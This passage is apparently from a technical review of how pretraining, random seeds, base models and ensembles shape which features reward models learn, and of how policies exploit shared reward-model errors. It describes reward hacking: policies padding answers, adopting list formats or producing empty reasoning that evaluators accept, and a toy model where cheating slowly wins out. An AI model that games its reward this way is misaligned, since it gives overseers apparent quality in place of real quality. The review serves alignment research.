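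In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth. They also found that, for simple linear models, increasingly large steps can speed up convergence considerably. But Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately, can lead to a different limiting direction. Developers often train reward models with such methods, so the theorem helps explain the influence of feature strength but doesn't predict the finished model.

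### Keeping pretrained features or learning new ones

A real network can also change its features during training. In what researchers call the lazy regime, the features stay close to their starting state and training mostly changes how the network combines them. In the feature-learning or "rich" regime, training reshapes the features to suit the task.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) worked out when each regime occurs in a very simple network, where the weight on each feature is the product of a first-layer weight and an output weight. They pretrained the network on one task, reset the output weights to a chosen size, and fine-tuned the network with squared-error loss until it fit the new data exactly. Many settings of the weights would fit the data, and the network ends at the one that minimises a penalty determined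 by the sizes of the starting weights.

The table gives three limiting cases for the worked example, where the target margin is 5 and the pairs differ by 3 in length and 1 in quality. In the last row, the weight on quality after pretraining is 21 times the weight on length.

| Regime | Penalty | Weight on length | Weight on quality | Margin on reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, pretraining ignored | Sum of squared weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
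| Feature learning, pretraining ignored | Sum of absolute weights | 1.67 | 0 | −5 |
| Lazy, pretraining reused | Sum of squared weights, each divided by the size of the pretrained weight | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Learning new features makes the problem slightly worse in this example. The second penalty favours using few features, and length needs less weight than quality because each unit of weight on length adds three units of margin. Reusing pretrained features helps only if the pretrained model put more than nine times as much weight on quality as on length.

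Large initial weights, or large output weights at the start of fine-tuning, make the network rely less on its pretraining. Anguita and colleagues also prove that a network cannot both fully reuse its pretrained features and fully favour using few of them. In an intermediate regime it does some of both, and relatively small initial weights in the early layers help it reach that regime.

They tested these predictions on an image network that they pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two others, repeating this with 50 random splits. Smaller early layers improved accuracy on new images, though the individual settings did not always rank in that order. Shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning helped at intermediate sample sizes. A reward-model developer could easily do the same by starting the scoring layer close to zero. But the experiments did not include a proxy, so they do not show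 that this change would reduce reliance on one.

The learning rate also matters. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter language models to follow instructions at a range of learning rates. At equal training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their hidden states had rotated further from those of the original model.

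Most of the rotation happened early. Within a single update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Larger steps therefore changed the features more per unit of loss removed. Rofin and colleagues also found that decaying the learning rate late in pretraining makes a model more prone to this drift, so two checkpoints of the same language model may keep their features to different degrees when fine-tuned the same way.

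A reward model trained for one pass at a low learning rate probably stays near the lazy regime. Whether it learns to reward length or correctness then depends mainly on how strongly the pretrained model represents each. If the pretrained model barely represents correctness, brief training will not build that feature. Longer training or larger steps could build it, but the gradient also reinforces any feature that already lowers the loss, which may be length.

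### Fine-tuning seeds

Reward models that differ only in the seed of the scoring layer start with the same pretrained features. They can still turn out differently if those features change during training, as early experiments with text classifiers showed.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples. On held-out examples from the same source, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that relied on the two sentences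 sharing the same words would get all of these pairs wrong.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that fit the training data about equally well. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence for this in the same models. They measured the loss along a straight line from one model's weights to another's. The loss stayed low between models that made similar errors on the swapped sentences, but rose to a barrier between models that relied on shared words and models that did not, as it would between two separate valleys.

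Juneja and colleagues tested whether models that relied on shortcuts would stop doing so with longer training, by following runs on a related task, detecting duplicate questions. Some models near the boundary between groups drifted towards the better group, but those well inside their own group moved deeper into it. By contrast, a linear scoring layer on a frozen network reaches the same result from any starting weights.

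A model whose starting weights help it avoid one shortcut may still learn another. In the sentence task, the models that did better on swapped words tended to use a different shortcut, which treated any complete phrase within a sentence as implied by that sentence.

Seeds appear to matter less for the average accuracy of current reward models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five seeds, and the RewardBench2 scores varied by about 0.011 overall but by 0.072 in one category that depends on subtle differences between answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed in experiments with three language models. Neither experiment measured reliance on a known proxy, and the BERT models also seemed similar until someone tested them on sentences where the shortcut failed.

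### Changing the base model

Using a different base model changes the features themselves, and Christian and colleagues measured how this affects reward models. They studied ten models from the RewardBench ranking, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They had each reward model score individual words as answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world. The words came from lists that psychologists use to study values. They included agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

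When ranking words as the best thing, Llama-based models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

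The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which is good evidence that the scores reflect what the words mean and not just how familiar they are. Christian and colleagues also found differences on five moral themes, but these are harder to interpret because Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both the best and the worst thing. A general tendency to score such words highly could explain part of the result.

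The same split between agency and communion appeared in the language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. It was present both in the instruction-trained versions and in the original pretrained ones. To find which words separated the two families most, Christian and colleagues calculated

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the comparison. They compared every pairing of Llama and Gemma models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, 21 in all, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in each.

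Publicly available reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The gap in values between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing before it closed.

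More preference data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000 and concluded that closing it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the pairs made little difference. But a third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and still differed from both after training on about 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and may also have preserved its values.

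These results show that the base model can have a lasting effect on a reward model, but they are weaker evidence about proxies such as length. Ordinary preference pairs rarely depend on whether freedom is better than love, so training on them may change the weights that determine these scores only slightly. Length differs in almost every pair, so training should override the base model's starting preference about length much faster. Fein and colleagues tested two Skywork models of 8 billion parameters, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and both became less accurate when correct solutions were padded, so changing the base model did not remove that bias.

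Christian and colleagues also fixed the random seeds in their own training runs, so those runs do not show how much the gap would vary between seeds.

### Teaching the concept before the proxy

If pretraining has such influence, developers might use it to make the intended feature available before the model learns a proxy. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) makes this kind of argument for a hypothetical AI system trained to produce diamonds, a simpler goal than acting on human values.

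The system first learns from a large body of data that includes many diamonds, so it already has a concept of them when reward training begins. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things, such as sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. Of the network's existing concepts, "diamond" best separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so Turner expects gradient updates to link the behaviour to that concept. Once the system regularly earns reward by seeking diamonds, little gradient remains to replace the concept with another, so gradient starvation, which usually preserves the proxy, would preserve the intended feature.

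Turner expects a pretrained network to learn simple extensions of its existing features most quickly. The post also mentions a suggestion to put a written label under the diamond to activate the diamond concept more strongly. In the worked example's terms, this would increase the strength of the intended feature. But if only diamonds carried the label, the system could learn to seek the label.

For a reward model, the equivalent would be to train first on pairs in which length and quality disagree, and then on ordinary pairs. In the worked example, if the first stage gives quality a weight of 2.5, the model starts to rank the reversed pair wrongly at a margin of 5.625. With a weight of 5, this happens at a margin of 11.25, which takes about 290 times as long to reach. At that weight, the error signal on the ordinary pairs starts at 0.0067 instead of 0.5, so the length weight grows very slowly.

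That protection depends on the model already ranking the later pairs correctly. Human preference data contain conflicting labels, which keep producing error signals however good the first stage was. If the features are fixed, training on the later pairs moves the model towards the same minimum regardless of what it learned before. Mixing the contrasting pairs into all of training would be safer, because it changes the minimum.

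In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), Soares objects that training would also produce attachments to glittering things, to stones cut in particular ways, and to being near diamonds. Turner replies that the system could acquire these alongside an attachment to diamonds, but agrees that the right concept may not form properly and calls this a primary way for the plan to go wrong. His reply is weaker for a reward model, because a policy can exploit any reward for glitter even if the model also rewards diamonds.

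A commenter on Turner's post questions whether what a network learns early determines what it learns later, an effect called path dependence. The commenter argues that each update changes a larger network relatively less, and that training behaves more as it would in a linear model, where early learning affects later learning less. However, developers also train larger networks on more data, which the commenter says could restore the effect. The commenter also doubts that gradient descent favours the feature that is already succeeding, since each step strengthens every input that would have helped. Finally, the commenter finds it too good to be true that path dependence would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replies that this is no reason for the plan to fail.

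The commenter's point about size weakens the case for relying on the order of training, but not for better pretraining. A large network that behaves almost linearly keeps its pretrained features, so their strength matters more. Turner also cites a study finding that networks with different architectures learn the examples in real datasets in a similar order. If that holds for preference pairs, networks with different random starting weights may all learn the easy proxy first, and a developer would have to change what the network represents to get a different result.

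### Toy models of reinforcement learning

The policy's starting weights also affect how it responds to a flawed reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolated this effect by training two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the other had trained on a further 5 billion tokens. The outcomes differed, even though the rewards were unrelated to the answers' quality.

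Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, uses a small mathematical model to show how such differences can grow. A policy chooses among three actions, and each action has an adjustable score that sets its probability. Training changes the score of an action in proportion to

probability of the action × (its reward − average reward)

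If two actions earn the same high reward, the more probable one gets the larger increase in probability, so its lead keeps growing. A small initial difference can therefore determine which of two equally rewarded behaviours the policy ends up with.

In another version, an honest attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average, because the policy can solve only 80% of cases, while cheating always earns 1 and failure earns nothing. Suppose the policy attempts the task honestly 30% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and fails otherwise. The average reward is 0.25, so the update is 0.165 for honest attempts and 0.0075 for cheating, and honest attempts increase much faster. Once the policy is honest 99% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. The updates are then about −0.002 for honest attempts and +0.002 for cheating, so cheating slowly becomes more common. Geodesic notes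 that in this model the policy always converges to the highest reward eventually, so a good start only delays the failure, as with the head start for quality.

Real training estimates these updates from a limited number of sampled answers, so the result depends partly on chance. In Geodesic's simulations with small samples and large steps, policies with identical starting probabilities ended with different behaviours, depending on which behaviours were sampled first. Some starting points that avoided cheating under exact updates led to it in some sampled runs.

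Geodesic also models a policy with two possible motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The motive that is more common at the start comes to dominate. Since both earn the same reward, the training curves are identical in either case, and only a test in new conditions reveals which motive dominates. The group presents these models as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models. It does cite an experiment in which language models showed a similar outcome, but researchers had deliberately given those models a mixture of behaviours through supervised training before reinforcement learning.

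## Ensembles of reward models with different starting points

If starting weights affect which feature a reward model learns, a developer can train an ensemble, a group of reward models with different starting weights, and combine their scores into one. The developer does not need to know which member learned the intended feature, as long as the members make different mistakes and therefore give different scores to the answers a policy would exploit.

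### How disagreement can catch an error

Suppose three reward models score three answers to a factual question. One answer is off-topic but contains a phrase that only model 1 rewards. All three models reward padding. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
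| Off-topic | 4.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Wrong and padded | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The mean still ranks the off-topic answer above the correct one, because one model's large error outweighs the accurate scores from the other two. The other three rules rank the off-topic answer below the correct one. None of the rules detects the problem with the padded answer, because the models give it similar scores.

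Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance:

score = mean − λ × variance

Here λ sets how much disagreement between members lowers the score. Taking the minimum avoids having to tune λ, but a low score from one member gives a good answer a low score overall. Any cautious rule also lowers the score of a good answer that is unusual enough to make the members disagree.

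Cautious rules need the models' scores to share a zero point, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure this. If model 1's scores for a prompt were all raised by 10 points, its score would never be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the zero point by adding a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum in each training pair.

### Random starting points in the worked example

In the worked example, a linear reward model started with a quality weight of +2.5 and was trained until its training margin reached 5. Its weights on length and quality were then 0.75 and 2.75, and its margin on the reversed pair, in which the better answer is shorter, was +0.5. If a second model starts with a quality weight of −2.5 and is trained to the same margin, its weights on length and quality are 2.25 and −1.75, and its margin on the reversed pair is −8.5.

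The mean of the two margins on the reversed pair is −4, the same as for a single model that starts with both weights at zero. Training never changes the part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training margin, and those parts cancel in the average. A thousand random starts that average to zero would give the same result, so averaging does not make the ensemble rely more on quality.

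Both models give the training pairs a margin of 5, but they differ by 9 points on the reversed pair. Only this disagreement shows that the training data did not determine how to rank the reversed pair. The next table shows the result of applying a cautious rule when the models disagree, with scores measured relative to the short, poor answer.

| Answer | Model starting at +2.5 | Model starting at −2.5 | Mean | Minimum |
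|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and poor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short and good | 2.75 | −1.75 | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| Long and poor | 2.25 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Long and good | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Taking the minimum halves the reward for length without quality, so a policy gains less from padding. But it also lowers the score of the short, good answer by the same 2.25 points, so the margin on the reversed pair stays at −4. It also ranks the short, good answer below the short, poor one. The rule favours answers in which length and quality rise together, as they did in training, and does not identify whether people wanted length or quality.

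Even this disagreement can disappear as training continues, because ensemble members that share fixed features all approach the same weights if the labels conflict. Random seeds leave the amount of disagreement to chance, unlike methods that train members to disagree.

### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most direct test of different starting points for reward models. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each network with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The pretraining seed set both the initial weights and the text sample, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

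Two of the tasks used human preference pairs, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for replies by a helpful assistant. The third scored whether a news summary was faithful to its source, using labels for single examples instead of pairs.

The 25 models for each task had similar accuracy on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 points).

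The reward models' scores diverged when Eisenstein and colleagues used the models to select answers. Before selection, the 3-billion-parameter models gave Reddit summaries an average score of 0.67. In best-of-64 sampling, the model that made the selection gave its chosen summaries an average of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed gave those summaries 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35. About 11% of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the fine-tuning seed changed, and 24% when the pretraining seed changed. Rescoring would not remove any overestimate shared by all the models.

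In best-of-16 sampling, two reward models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two with different pretraining seeds. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty increased the disagreement.

This is underspecification, a term Eisenstein and colleagues take from D'Amour and colleagues (2022). The BERT models that differed on swapped sentences are another example.

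Each ensemble contained five models that differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed. The table gives results for the mean score, with best-of-64 sampling for summaries and best-of-32 for assistant replies. The figures show how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected answer higher than an ordinary answer from the starting policy.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
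|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The gain from ensembling was 1.4 to 2.6 times as large when the pretraining seed varied as when only the fine-tuning seed did. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. For the best ensemble on summaries, the mean reached 90.0%, the mean minus the standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. On summaries, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest models. Extreme errors by a single member, like the off-topic score in the invented table, were probably too rare for caution to help much.

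In reinforcement learning, varying the pretraining seed helped most when the KL penalty was weak. With 220-million-parameter reward models on the assistant task and a penalty of 0.1, the larger model gave the policies similar scores: 1.43 with a single reward model, 1.50 with an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds and 1.51 with an ensemble of different pretraining seeds. With a penalty of 0.025, the scores were −0.35, 0.04 and 1.22, in the same order. The pretraining-seed ensemble's score had also fallen, from 1.75 at a penalty of 0.05.

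The larger T5 model used as a judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, as the judge. In best-of-n sampling, both types of ensemble still beat single models. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds significantly beat those with different fine-tuning seeds on summaries but not on assistant replies. PaLM 2's ratings also showed a larger decline in quality during reinforcement learning than the T5 model's ratings did.

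Ensembles helped little with faithful news summarisation, and the type of seed hardly mattered. The policy could score well by writing shorter summaries, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models gave this strategy high scores.

### Errors that every member shares

Several spurious features persisted even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on the assistant task against an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter reward models, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. Three of the five models produced a similar rise when used alone. In the preference data, about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected answers were lists, so when only one answer in a pair used a list, it won about as often as it lost. The labels as a whole therefore gave little reason to reward lists, although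 rounding could hide a small preference.

Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. The human labels slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but the policy went far beyond anything in the training data. Faithful news summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers. But far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

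Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose each of J members has errors with variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The error in their mean score then has variance

σ² × ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

Five members with independent errors cut the variance to a fifth of its original value. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to 0.6 of that value, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.5. In general, J members whose errors have correlation ρ reduce the variance as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited ensemble is equivalent to only 2.

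Best-of-K sampling searches for answers with favourable errors. If v is the variance of the mean's error, and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v log K)

This ignores any constant offset for the prompt, which does not affect the selection. For K = 64 and σ = 1, the limit is 2.88 for one model, 1.29 for five independent models and 2.23 for five models with a correlation of 0.5.

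Disagreement among the members does not reveal the error they share. The expected variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which falls to zero as their errors become identical. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' scores alone can recover a shared error. If every member scores padded answers 1 point too high, the scores are the same as if padded answers really were 1 point better and the members had made no error. Telling these cases apart requires outside information about quality.

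For the same reason, disagreement may be a poor guide to which pairs people should label next. Gleave and Irving tried using it this way with language reward models in 2022, but Afrin and Shihab report that it did no better than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving thought this might be because all their ensemble members started from the same pretrained network.

Some theory is more favourable to ensembles because it assumes that their members have no shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly an ensemble's average converges. It treats the members, such as models from different training runs, as independent draws that approximate the true reward. If every run learns the same bias from the same preference pairs, the average converges to a reward with that bias.

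Varying the labellers could help where varying the seeds does not. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) consider labellers who each base their choices on some of an answer's features. Under assumptions that include linear rewards, they prove that a learner can recover the intended features if every labeller uses all of them and no spurious feature influences every labeller. The learner cannot distinguish a spurious feature that influences every labeller from an intended one, just as an ensemble cannot distinguish an error shared by all its members from quality.

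### Why simulated preferences gave better results

Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles than Eisenstein's group, even though their ensemble members differed only in the initial scoring layer and the order of the data. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. Most of their results concern reward models with 44 million parameters.

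In best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined when the ensemble used its members' minimum score or penalised the variance between their scores, but with noisy labels it did decline when the ensemble used their mean. In reinforcement learning, these first two methods prevented a decline when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which held back the policy's improvement. Four or five reward models per ensemble were enough to get these benefits.

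With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold as a policy trained against their mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that training against the mean moved the policy towards answers that some members overrated, and that caution helped by limiting this.

These results probably differ from those on human preferences because the experiments allowed different kinds of error. When a gold model supplied the labels, any proxy it rewarded counted as quality, so learning that proxy was not an error. The remaining errors came from label noise and small networks, and these are more likely to vary between ensemble members. With human labels, a bias shared by all members can still count as an error.

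Training time may also have contributed. Coste and colleagues stopped most reinforcement learning runs after 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty, which gave the policy more time to find errors that the reward models shared.

### Cheaper forms of ensemble

The ensemble that needs the least compute puts several scoring layers on one network, because each extra layer adds almost none. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with three such layers and reports less overoptimisation than with a single layer. However, the layers all take the same hidden state as input, so none of them can score correctness if the network does not represent it.

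Low-rank adapters allow more variation. They leave each large weight matrix W fixed and add a learned correction BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, an adapter has 65,536 entries instead of 16.8 million. Members can share the original weights in memory, but each adapter produces its own hidden states, so scoring still takes a separate pass for each member. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of scoring layers.

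Another approach averages the weights of several reward models to make a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one member. In a linear model with fixed features, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores, so the two models in the worked example would merge into one with a margin of −4 on the reversed pair. The merged model also discards the disagreement, which was the only useful information in that example. In deep networks, averaging the weights and averaging the scores can give different results, but the members normally need to share a pretrained network, because corresponding weights in separately pretrained networks may not have the same function. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on adapters and weight averaging has varied only the fine-tuning, which was the weaker source of diversity in their tests.

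A single reward model can also approximate an ensemble by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use dropout to estimate how uncertain each score is, then group answers with similar scores and give each group the same reward. They had found that reward models often give different scores to equally good answers. When a prompt asked for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, one model gave two correct names scores of −1.3 and −19.3, and a wrong name −18.8.

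When Viswanathan and colleagues added a spurious reward for style, training on the raw scores made the model worse at following instructions, and grouping the scores protected against this. On three benchmarks of instruction-following and mathematics, grouped rewards were never significantly worse than raw ones and were often much better. The paper's basic proof assumes that spurious features change a score by less than half the gap between neighbouring levels of quality. A policy that can keep making its responses longer may eventually break that assumption. Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout, like ensembles, to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, so it may also miss shared errors.

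### Members from different model families

The T5 experiments date from 2023 and used models of at most 3 billion parameters, all with the same design and pretraining corpus. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma can differ in the values they reward, so mixing model families might provide more variety than changing seeds. Studies from 2026 suggest that mixing families adds less variety than hoped.

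In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to choose the better answer in 1,000 RewardBench pairs. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for independent judges with the same individual accuracies. Finding the best judge requires knowing the correct answers, so a developer could not always choose it in advance.

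Using models from different developers did not guarantee different errors. On a separate task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's effective size fell from 2.18 to 1.93. These judges followed written instructions and were not trained on a common set of preference pairs. Such training could make their errors even more alike.

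Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy to solve school arithmetic problems. Four language models with different base networks, including the policy itself, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities. This rule is already fairly cautious, because one very low probability pulls the average down sharply.

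With a panel of evaluators, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept increasing, as had happened with a single evaluator. The policy learned patterns of empty reasoning that most of the panel accepted. Giving a single evaluator some of the true answers worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts supplied the true answer for 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10%, accuracy stayed stable.

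Afrin and Shihab found a modest benefit from a mixed ensemble in best-of-32 sampling on arithmetic. They used five evaluators from three families to score answers from a small language model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt. Averaging the five scores raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single evaluator (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate rules for combining scores clearly beat the mean. The experiment could easily have missed small differences between rules, because it had only 120 test problems and many of them had no correct candidate.

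None of these three studies trained reward models from different families on the same human preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against them. Such an experiment would show whether the advantage of different pretraining seeds grows when the architecture and pretraining data also differ.

### Whether the benefit justifies the cost

An ensemble of five full models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single member. Varying the pretraining seed also means repeating pretraining, the stage that takes the most computation, though developers can avoid this by using existing language models from different families. They would then need to put the scores on a common scale, since a member with a wider range of scores has more influence on the mean.

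An alternative to an ensemble is a single larger reward model trained with the same resources. Eisenstein and colleagues tested both options, with five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining seeds (3.85 billion parameters in total) and a single 3-billion-parameter model. The two performed about equally on summaries, at 85.0% and 85.3%, and the ensemble did slightly better on assistant replies, at 79.2% against 77.9%. Five of the smallest models, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, did worse than one 770-million-parameter model on both tasks. The larger T5 judge may have favoured reward models closer to its own size.

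*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared one reward model with three smaller ones of about the same total size, using the variance penalty. The table shows how often a separate judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | One reward model | Three smaller reward models |
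|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The ensemble did worse on summaries and better on general instructions. But on instructions its policies finished close to where they had started, so it prevented damage without improving the answers. The ensemble results for the last four rows come from one run each. With Pythia 1B, larger members did not help, so the members' small size does not fully explain the poor result on summaries.

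Ono and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one reward model. It calculates how much the scoring layer would have to change to move an answer's score across the average for its prompt. Answers that need only a small change count for less in training or push the policy in the opposite direction. This method did better than the ensemble in all six settings and took about the same time per step. However, it gives the most weight to judgements that small changes to the scoring layer would not reverse, which could include those based on a strong preference for length.

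## Training models to use different features on purpose

Researchers have tried to produce variety deliberately instead of relying on seeds, mostly with image classifiers. Some penalise models for using the same features or making the same predictions, so that a second model cannot lower its loss by using the feature the first one learned. Others join the features of several trained networks and fit a new output layer to them, which gives that layer more features to use.

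### Penalising similar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many small classifiers at once on the hidden state of a shared network. The gradient of a classifier's top score with respect to that hidden state shows which features would change the score. If two classifiers have gradients that point the same way, they probably rely on the same features. The training objective was

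sum of classification losses + λ × sum of (gradient of classifier i · gradient of classifier j)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of classifiers and all training examples. The first term makes every classifier fit the labels. The second makes their predictions diverge as inputs move away from the training examples.

The main experiment used collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In training, any one of the four images was enough to predict the label, but in each test only one still matched it. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier on each test, where chance is 50%.

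| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 classifiers, different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 classifiers, gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 classifiers, gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only the tested image predictive in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

When only the seeds differed, all 32 classifiers used the digit. Spectral decoupling did not help either. Training models to use different features produced smaller gains on ordinary photographs. For recognising an activity against an unfamiliar background, the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers rose from 64.9% to 67.1%.

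Perpendicular gradients do not guarantee that any model isolates the intended feature. For a linear reward model, the gradient is the vector of weights. In the worked example, the preferred answer is always 3 units longer and 1 unit better, so two models trained to a margin of 5 could have weights on length and quality of (1.67, 0) and (0, 5). These are perpendicular, so they satisfy the penalty, and the second model scores only quality. But (1, 2) and (2, −1) are also perpendicular and also give a margin of 5. On the reversed pair, where the better answer is shorter, their margins are −1 and −7, so both models rank it wrongly. Averaging their weights gives (1.5, 0.5), the same weights that ordinary training produces. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that training too few models may leave robust and spurious features entangled in one model.

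### Penalising agreement on unlabelled data
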